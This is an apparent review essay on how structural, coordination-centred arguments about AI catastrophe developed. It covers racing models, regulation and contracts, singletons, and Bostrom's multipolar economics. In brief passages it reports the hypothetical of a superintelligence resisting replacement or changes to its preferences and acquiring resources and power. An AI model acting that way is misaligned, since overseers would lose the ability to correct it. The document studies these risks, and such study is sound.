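# The structural case for AI catastrophe: how coordination-centered thinking about AI risk developed from 2014 to 2025

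## Two grounds for expecting an AI catastrophe

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence will lead to catastrophe disagree about why. Some worry about the AI systems themselves. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend, and people might be unable to stop a system much smarter than they are if it pursued some other goal. Others worry about how the companies, states and institutions that build and use AI interact. Each has reasons to move faster and hand over more control to AI than is good for all of them together, and they may fail to agree on a limit even if every system does exactly what its owner wants.

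Technical pessimism is a convenient name for the view that catastrophe is likely because advanced AI is hard to align. Structural pessimism is the view that catastrophe is likely because of competition and failed coordination. It developed later, mostly between 2013 and 2025.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and as alignment

Both views concern an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He reserved the word "existential" for outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The world wars and AIDS, though terrible, do not qualify because humanity as a whole could recover from them.

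The second half of that definition matters to structural pessimists because in many of their scenarios people stay alive for a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one version in which humans keep considerable wealth but can no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. The paper counts this as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall below today's. The structural case is therefore weaker for a reader who cares only about extinction.

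On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI system is trying to do what you want it to do. The definition concerns the system's aims, so a system that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is still aligned. "You" can be anyone, so an aligned system might be trying to do what a bank wants or what an army wants, and those wishes can clash.

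*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), uses a wider definition, under which a system may be aligned with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If "aligned" always meant aligned with all of humanity, the idea of aligned systems driving their owners into a ruinous contest would be nearly contradictory. It is not contradictory under intent alignment, which is what "aligned" means from here on.

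### Why sensible parties can race

The standard picture of failed coordination is the prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B are each about to finish a powerful AI system, and being first is worth 10. If both run full safety tests, or both skip them, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 5. If only one skips the tests, it is sure to be first. But each company that skips them also adds an expected loss of 3 from accidents, which both companies bear. The table lists A's result before B's.

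| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| A skips | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A gets −3 by testing and −1 by skipping. Skipping is better by 2 either way, and the same goes for B, so both skip and get −1 when they could have had 5. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. Both testing is not, because either company could raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by skipping. Neither company has to be stupid or wicked for this to happen. When A skips, it gains 2 and lowers B's payoff by 8, but A considers only its own gain when deciding.

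Once both have skipped a safeguard, neither has an advantage, and they face the same choice about the next one. If they both skip that one too, each falls from −1 to −7. This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party cuts safety because the others do, until all are worse off.

This result depends heavily on the numbers. If the accident loss is 6 instead of 3, the dilemma disappears. A company that skips testing now gains 5 but loses 6, so each company tests whatever the other does. Competition therefore produces the race only if the companies also believe that the danger to themselves is modest compared with the prize. If both believe the loss is 3 when it is actually 6, both will skip testing and get −7 each. How dangerous the systems are is largely a technical question, so the structural argument already depends on the technical one here.

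*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a real case similar to this one ("p(doom)" is slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% in interviews, and all three were still building AI at the time of writing. Someone in A's position might do that, reasoning that stopping alone would give up the prize and leave most of the danger in place. But someone who simply thinks the benefits are worth the gamble might do the same, so we can't infer the reason from the behaviour alone.

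Another version of the argument relies on selection rather than deliberate choice. As AI Impacts, a research group, describes it, competition can lead to outcomes that every party dislikes, because behaviour that survives well spreads, and AI may make the relevant competitions more intense. If careful companies go out of business, careless ones remain, whether or not anyone chose to be careless.

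*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) criticizes the AI safety literature for documenting the race without formally analyzing why coordination fails. This seems too harsh on the literature as a whole, since a formal model of teams racing to build AI has existed since 2013. The criticism is still a fair warning against claiming that a situation is a prisoner's dilemma without checking the payoffs.

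### One authority or many

A fine would solve the companies' problem. With a fine of 3 for skipping the tests, a company gets 4 from skipping and 5 from testing if the other company tests, and −4 from skipping and −3 from testing if the other does not. Both companies then test. But someone has to be able to collect the fine from both, and usually no body can do this with states. Bostrom noted in 2002 that strategic bargaining can block a treaty even when everybody would be better off if everybody signed. He also did not think foresight was enough, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

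Bostrom calls a body that could always collect the fine a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would qualify. Even a moral code could count if it had spread everywhere and its followers favoured one another, so that it was in people's interest to comply. Singletons can contain a great variety of independent groups, but all of them can solve global coordination problems.

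The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which many actors or AI systems hold power after advanced AI arrives and none can impose its will on the rest. Arms races would remain possible, and so would the slower competitive pressures that worried Bostrom more than they worried most of his contemporaries.

A singleton is not necessarily safer. When one state among many ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. Bostrom pointed out that none of this would help under a bad singleton, which might also be perpetually stable. Some coordination also works without a singleton, and he allowed that imperfectly enforced regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. He worried about technologies where a single breach could be fatal, and much of the later argument depends on whether advanced AI is one of them.

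### Four combinations

Combining the two problems gives four possible worlds. The table shows roughly what a pure technical pessimist and a pure structural pessimist would expect in each.

| | Coordination achieved | Coordination not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | Technical: the main danger is over. Structural: probably safe, if whoever enforces the limits is decent. | Technical: the main danger is over, and ordinary rivalry remains. Structural: catastrophe is still likely, because each system loyally serves a party that competition is pushing along. |
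| Alignment not solved | Technical: safe only for as long as everyone refrains from building the most capable systems. Structural: a good chance, because the parties can afford to wait. | Technical: catastrophe, and a single careless developer may be enough. Structural: catastrophe, and the race is what uses up the time for safety work. |

The main disagreement is about what would happen in a world with aligned AI but no coordination. Kulveit and colleagues state that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", since institutions could still drift away from human interests as AI replaces the people they used to depend on. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written that he assigns the largest single share of his probability of existential failure, which may be well under half, to problems other than individual systems being misaligned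 with their users or creators. A technical pessimist can answer that the owners of aligned systems don't want to die or lose control either, and would have extremely capable help in avoiding both. That answer has been disputed since 2019.

Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. His view does not fit neatly into either camp. He adds that much alignment work, even when well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, solving alignment without limiting who can use these capabilities, and for what, might make matters worse.

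Catastrophe could still happen even with aligned AI and full coordination. One of the disasters in Bostrom's 2002 paper is a world government run by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The superintelligence would be perfectly aligned with that group, and nobody else would have a say.

The two problems are more connected than the table suggests. Alignment research takes time, and a race leaves less of it, so a failure to coordinate makes a failure of alignment more likely. If alignment turned out to be cheap and easy, however, competitors would have much less safety work to cut.

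### Overlapping views and a loose label

Many people hold both views, and their differences are often ones of emphasis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the threat of misaligned AI, the technical ground, and concludes that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Christiano told AXRP that he thinks most often about alignment but sees other ways for AI to go badly.

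*The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano, to nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. A single figure does not show how much of the danger a person attributes to misaligned machines and how much to human rivalry.

"Structural pessimism" is also a label for arguments, and few of the people who made them would apply it to themselves. Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, two scholars of AI governance who enter this history in 2019, wanted policymakers to notice a neglected source of risk, which is different from predicting doom. Bostrom is even harder to classify. In a 2002 paper, he thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he also disclaimed any wish to "wallow in gloom and doom" and recommended getting superintelligence early because it would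 help with other dangers. By 2005 he thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and a good one would remove the problem that structural pessimists worry about.

### Before 2014

Early writing on AI risk was mostly about the technical problem of a single machine and its goals. Burden and colleagues begin their account of superhuman AI with the statistician I. J. Good, who expected an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI. In his default scenario, the first AI to improve itself past the human level would have nearly absolute physical power over the world, which would leave hardly anyone to coordinate with. Steve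 Omohundro later argued that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is the main exception, although machines with bad goals appear in it too. It divides existential disasters into four kinds, defined partly in terms of "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has taken civilisation far beyond present human limits.

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology heads this list, which also includes a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device because someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem.
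- In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, perhaps because people have used up the resources they would need to rebuild after a collapse.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A flawed superintelligence or a repressive world regime could bring this about.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have all but disappeared.

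Bostrom thought two whimpers had significant probability. One was a hostile alien civilisation, which he was content to leave to future generations. The other was the erosion of human values by evolutionary development, which is the clearest precursor of the structural case.

Bostrom set out the argument in an appendix. Biological evolution in humans is slow because people reproduce slowly. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly and redesign themselves to compete better. Some of these beings, which Bostrom called hobbyists, might spend part of their resources on activities that are worthwhile but don't help them compete. They would be at a disadvantage against beings that put everything into growth. Bostrom argued that play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful, and that nothing ensures the useful activities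 of the future will be ones we value, or will even involve consciousness. He therefore didn't accept the evolution of play as evidence that competition leaves room for such activities.

The hobbyists' fate depends on how secure property is. If everyone's property is nearly perfectly secure, the hobbyists lose only in relative terms. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One grows by 10% a period, and the other, which spends a tenth of its returns on hobbies, grows by 9%. After 500 periods the hobbyists are far richer than they were, but they own only about 1% of the total. Bostrom thought this could be an existential disaster, depending on how much potential had been wasted. If property is not secure, the more efficient competitors take what the hobbyists have, and the hobbyists die out.

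A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to any society that did not. This is the two companies' problem on a much longer timescale. Bostrom concluded that the only way out may be a singleton, and that it might have to come early because the process could be difficult or impossible to halt later. He presented this as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. His two examples of a suitable singleton were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and building the latter would first require solving the alignment problem.

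## A 2013 model of teams racing to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the first formal model of an AI race, eleven years after Bostrom's 2002 paper. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Bostrom discusses the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the journal *AI & Society* published the report in 2016.

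Armstrong and colleagues assumed, without arguing for it, that careless work on AI can cause a disaster and that enough care prevents one. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety, so all the risk in the model's results comes from competition.

### The rules

The model has n teams. Each team's capability c is drawn independently at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

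A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, which is the same for all of them. If e is 0, the teams don't care who builds the AI as long as it works. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, whatever the value of µ. That gain outweighs any difference in ability if µ is 0.1, but rarely changes who wins if µ is 10.

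Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut too. The cuts continue until both are at 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24, so both teams stay at 0.5, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen total safety, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster.

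Unlike the companies in the earlier example that underestimated the accident loss, these teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's.

**No information.** Suppose all teams have chosen the same s, and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the team gains εes/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

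es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own team's capability, since they knew what people and money they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

**Private information.** A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety to it. A strong team will probably win anyway and can afford more precautions. It wins if every other team is weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A cut of ε costs it ε times that probability. The cut also lets the team overtake rivals slightly stronger than itself, and how many it overtakes depends on s′, the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting gain equal to cost and simplifying gives

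e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(en − e + 1)

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and the risk is high only if that team's capability is low.

**Public information.** When every team's capability is known, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore prefers to stay behind if Δ is at least es, so the leader can take precautions up to s = Δ/e without giving it a reason to overtake. If the two are equally capable, Δ is 0 and neither takes any precautions.

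Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]; if µ ≥ en − e + 1, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everybody's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]; if µ ≥ e, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

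These formulas give the following risks. They are illustrations and not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

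### What raises the risk

A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. As µ approaches 0, nobody takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, and that the best option was to steer research towards approaches where skimping on safety gains little. If alignment is easy and takes few resources, µ is high and the race is fairly harmless.

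Lower enmity also reduces the risk in all three cases, because losing matters less. Enmity is easier to influence, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a much stronger reason to take that risk.

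The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability (public information) than when each knows only its own (private information). With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak. With public information, it takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, which can easily happen even when both are strong. As µ grows, the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private information but only 1/µ with public information. For two teams at e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

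The exception is when both enmity and µ are low. In the table's third row, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. A runner-up that isn't very hostile gives up when it can see that it is well behind, so the leader can be careful. With private information, the leader doesn't know it is so far ahead, so it takes fewer precautions. For two teams at e = 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. The claim in the report's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too general.

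Adding teams usually increases the danger. With no information, each team is less likely to win and so loses less by cutting safety. With public information, the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink, since its average for n teams is µ/(n + 1). With private information, each team is less careful at any given capability, but the winner is likely to be more capable because it is the best of a larger group. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1 but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if µ is 5. Armstrong and colleagues did not take this as a reason to split teams up, because doing so would help only in very specific situations and the divided teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

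### Adding luck and differences between rivals

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues listed refinements they had left out, including uncertain capabilities, enmity that differs between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They thought the simple model was enough to provide useful insights. Later researchers have made most of these changes, and some of the insights hold up much better than others.

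One unrealistic feature is that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model for two states but gave the state that is behind a chance of winning by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

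They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 73% of the time if m is 2 and over 99% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. When m is close to 0, nobody cuts safety at all. The 2013 results describe the most decisive case, so they are close to the worst case. Uncertainty plays a similar role in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models states that either pause completely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner that is sure what it takes to build superintelligence may be encouraged to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

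Luck also changes the result about information. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier than private information only when m was above about 6. At that level a lead of just 0.1 already gives a state a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public information was safer. Total ignorance remained at least as safe as private information throughout. (They also give a formula for the value of µ above which public information becomes riskier when luck plays no part. It contains a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square, and at e = 0.5 it would put the switch at 2.4 instead of 1.7.)

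Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, set off the space race by showing the Americans that their rival was just ahead. These examples are interesting, but they are weak tests of the model, which is about how many precautions a team skips. The missile case in particular is about how many weapons a state built.

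As in the 2013 model, states choose the same or less safety when enmity is higher, and this holds in all three information scenarios. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assume that democracies mind it more than autocracies. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so one careless state makes the others less careful too.

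The effect of the gap between rivals is less clear. In the 2013 model, a close race was more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a multi-period model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. A desperate state that is far behind may have no better option than to gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

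The 2013 model also assumes that each added precaution slows a team by the same amount, though in practice the slowdown could vary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. When a lab halves the share it gives to research, from 50% to 25%, its arrival is delayed only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If some precautions cause so little delay, rivals may keep more of them than the 2013 rule implies.

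### Races with more than one move

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, and nobody can reward or punish anyone afterwards. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the single choice with many rounds of development. Players who skip precautions move faster by a factor v (1.5 in their main example) but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating an equilibrium, and the paper examines which behaviour spreads.

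If the final prize is close and very large, the result depends on whether p, the probability that an unsafe player loses the prize, is above two thresholds. When everyone is unsafe, they get their shares of the prize v times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is more than 1 − 1/v. Safe behaviour needs a higher p to spread, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety does better only if p is more than 1 − 1/(3v).

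With v = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, players are better off taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off behaving safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Above 78%, players become safe without any help. The greater the speed advantage, the larger the range of risks at which unsafe behaviour spreads, which agrees with the 2013 finding about µ.

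The outcome also depends on the time left until the prize. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players dominate when the prize is near, but players who are always safe, or who copy their opponent's last move, dominate when it is very distant. A race may therefore become less safe as the prize gets closer, an effect that can't appear in a single-round model.

The conclusion that risk-taking below 33% is good for everybody calls for caution. Han and colleagues report similar results when setbacks hit all the racers, but they still measure welfare by the racers' average benefit. That measure excludes people who had no chance of winning the prize but would die in an existential catastrophe.

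Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a similar game. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The races lasted at least five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that participants' attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but they found neither effect.

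In an exploratory analysis of data from 338 participants, they found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The pattern fits the idea of a race to the bottom, though the researchers found it only after their predictions had failed. Each player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one person's carelessness can ruin everybody.

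### Knowing what rivals are doing

Information plays a different role when rivals can respond to each other. In the 2013 model, each team learns how capable the others are, and then all the teams choose at the same time, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond by doing the same.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Advancing carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go beyond a certain point. At that point a firm would want to stop if its rival did, and it knows that the rival will see it stop and do the same. If the firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

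Even here, more transparency does not always help. Suppose each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can mean that a firm loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, an equilibrium in which they would have stopped early disappears, though it returns when detection becomes fast enough.

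*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to pause and start again. There is danger whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and if the danger is high enough, only restraint is. So two firms that care only about profit may hold back without a regulator. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain but does not rule out a race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until release, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival reacts.

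Gan considers an even more radical form of openness, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In the 2013 model, by contrast, equally capable teams that knew they were equal took no precautions at all, because a team could still get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's ideal case, rivals would immediately share any gain from doing so. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete.

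The 2013 finding about information is therefore the least robust of the four. Learning a close rival's capability can still be dangerous in a decisive race where each side moves once. But that danger is a poor reason for companies or states to hide their conduct from one another, because seeing what a rival does often makes restraint possible.

### Contracts and regulators

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might agree to leave the Nash equilibrium, but they did not model an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the model, a contract under which the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. The contract in effect lowers enmity, because losing hurts less when the winner keeps less.

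Two firms with e = 1 and µ = 1 that know each other's capability could sign a contract pledging half the prize. If they regard the donated half as 40% as bad as a disaster, the contract multiplies their enmity by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), reducing it to 0.625. The risk of disaster drops from 67% to 49%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, so both would want to sign. In the model, the contract takes effect only if every firm signs. Enforcement is the weak point, because the winning firm might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that can enforce itself under some conditions, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

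A regulator can also help, but it has to know what kind of race it is regulating. In Han and colleagues' model, penalties for unsafe behaviour raise welfare in the dilemma zone but can lower it where the risk of a setback is small. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory (2022)* summarises a possible solution from later work, which is to punish players for unsafe behaviour only if they had voluntarily promised to be safe. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without discouraging useful risks elsewhere.

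The effect of regulation also depends on what the regulator controls. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Requiring each lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety reduces this to 53.6%, while a common limit on research reduces it to 4.1%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. These figures depend on strong assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the speed he assumed. The figures are useful for comparing policies within the model, but they are weak evidence about the actual risk.

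### The number of competitors

Later models support the finding that extra competitors add danger. In Gan's model, every lab races harder when there are more of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. The 2013 exception, in which more teams meant a more capable and therefore more careful winner, can't occur in Gan's model because his labs are identical. The exception has not been refuted, but it is little reassurance because it requires capabilities to be secret and very unequal.

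Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. Below that market size, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. Cutting every firm's computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few competitors.

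Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes firms that delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. A race to the bottom is more likely if being first brings an advantage and the firms' technologies are similar. Waiting for rivals to make the mistakes is sensible with an ordinary product, but it doesn't protect firms from a technology whose first serious failure would also destroy those that waited.

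## Worlds of many powerful AI systems in Superintelligence and after, 2014 to 2016

The race models stop once somebody has built a powerful AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked what would come next if there were many powerful AI systems and none of them took over. He gave this question only one of fifteen chapters, and the book is mainly about the risk from a single misaligned superintelligence. In the preface, he writes that the control problem, how to control what a superintelligence would do, looks quite difficult. He thinks people would probably get only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. Others still built on the chapter about multipolar outcomes.

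Bostrom included it for two reasons. Some people might hope that several superintelligences would hold one another in check, making it less urgent to control each one. A world with many of them might also come about without anyone planning it.

### Workers, horses and owners

Bostrom began with a type of scenario that he associated mainly with the economist Robin Hanson, in which regulation is light, property rights are strong, and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. Some might be AI systems written from scratch, and others might be emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains that Hanson calls ems.

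Bostrom compared human workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. So far, machines have made human workers more productive too, and average wages have risen for a long time. But if a machine can do a year of bookkeeping for, say, $500, no employer who cares only about cost will pay a human bookkeeper more than that. Once machines are better and cheaper at nearly every job, wages fall below what a person needs to live on.

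The exceptions are jobs where customers want a human. Horses have such a niche too, and their number in the United States has recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans can afford to ride for fun. The economist Tyler Cowen expected jobs of this kind to matter much more. *Superintelligence 17*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes his prediction that smart machines will always complement somebody's work. He expected people who are good at working with the machines to become very rich and employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants. *Superintelligence 17* responds that when a machine can do everything a human can, it is hard to see how the human could earn more than the machine costs to run. The workers Cowen describes could earn more only if the rich keep preferring people.

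Bostrom thought that people could still become rich without wages. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income and workers about 70%. If machines count as capital and do all the work, the owners' share would approach 100%. If total income also grew a hundredfold, capital would earn nearly 10,000 units for every 30 it earns today, so even small savings would become a fortune.

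People with no savings would gain nothing directly. Bostrom noted that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth, often because they are young and have debts. But he thought pensions, charity or taxes could provide for people without savings. A single country might be able to pay everyone in the world a generous living wage with no larger a share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid. So mass unemployment is not the reason the chapter is so pessimistic.

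### Copying and the return of subsistence

The calculation above assumes a constant population. For most of history, whenever people produced more food, their numbers grew until most of them again had only enough to survive and replace themselves. This is called the Malthusian condition, after the economist Thomas Malthus. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has grown faster than population, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen. Bostrom regarded this period as a brief exception, because groups that want many children will eventually outgrow the rest.

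Bostrom (2009) had already used the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, as an example. Hutterite women had nine children on average, and the group kept growing although many people left. At that birth rate, a group grows as long as more than two of every nine children stay and have equally large families. The argument therefore depends on how many children keep their parents' habits, and people who leave can slow the process a great deal.

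Digital minds remove most of this delay. A population of them can double in minutes, and the copies start with the same habits as the original. An owner has a reason to keep copying a worker as long as the next copy earns more than its hardware costs, and competition among the copies drives their wages down to that cost.

One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that people could stay ahead of population growth by spreading through space. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between years 10,000 and 20,000 of an expansion at constant speed, the volume civilisation occupies would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every thousand years would grow 1,024-fold.

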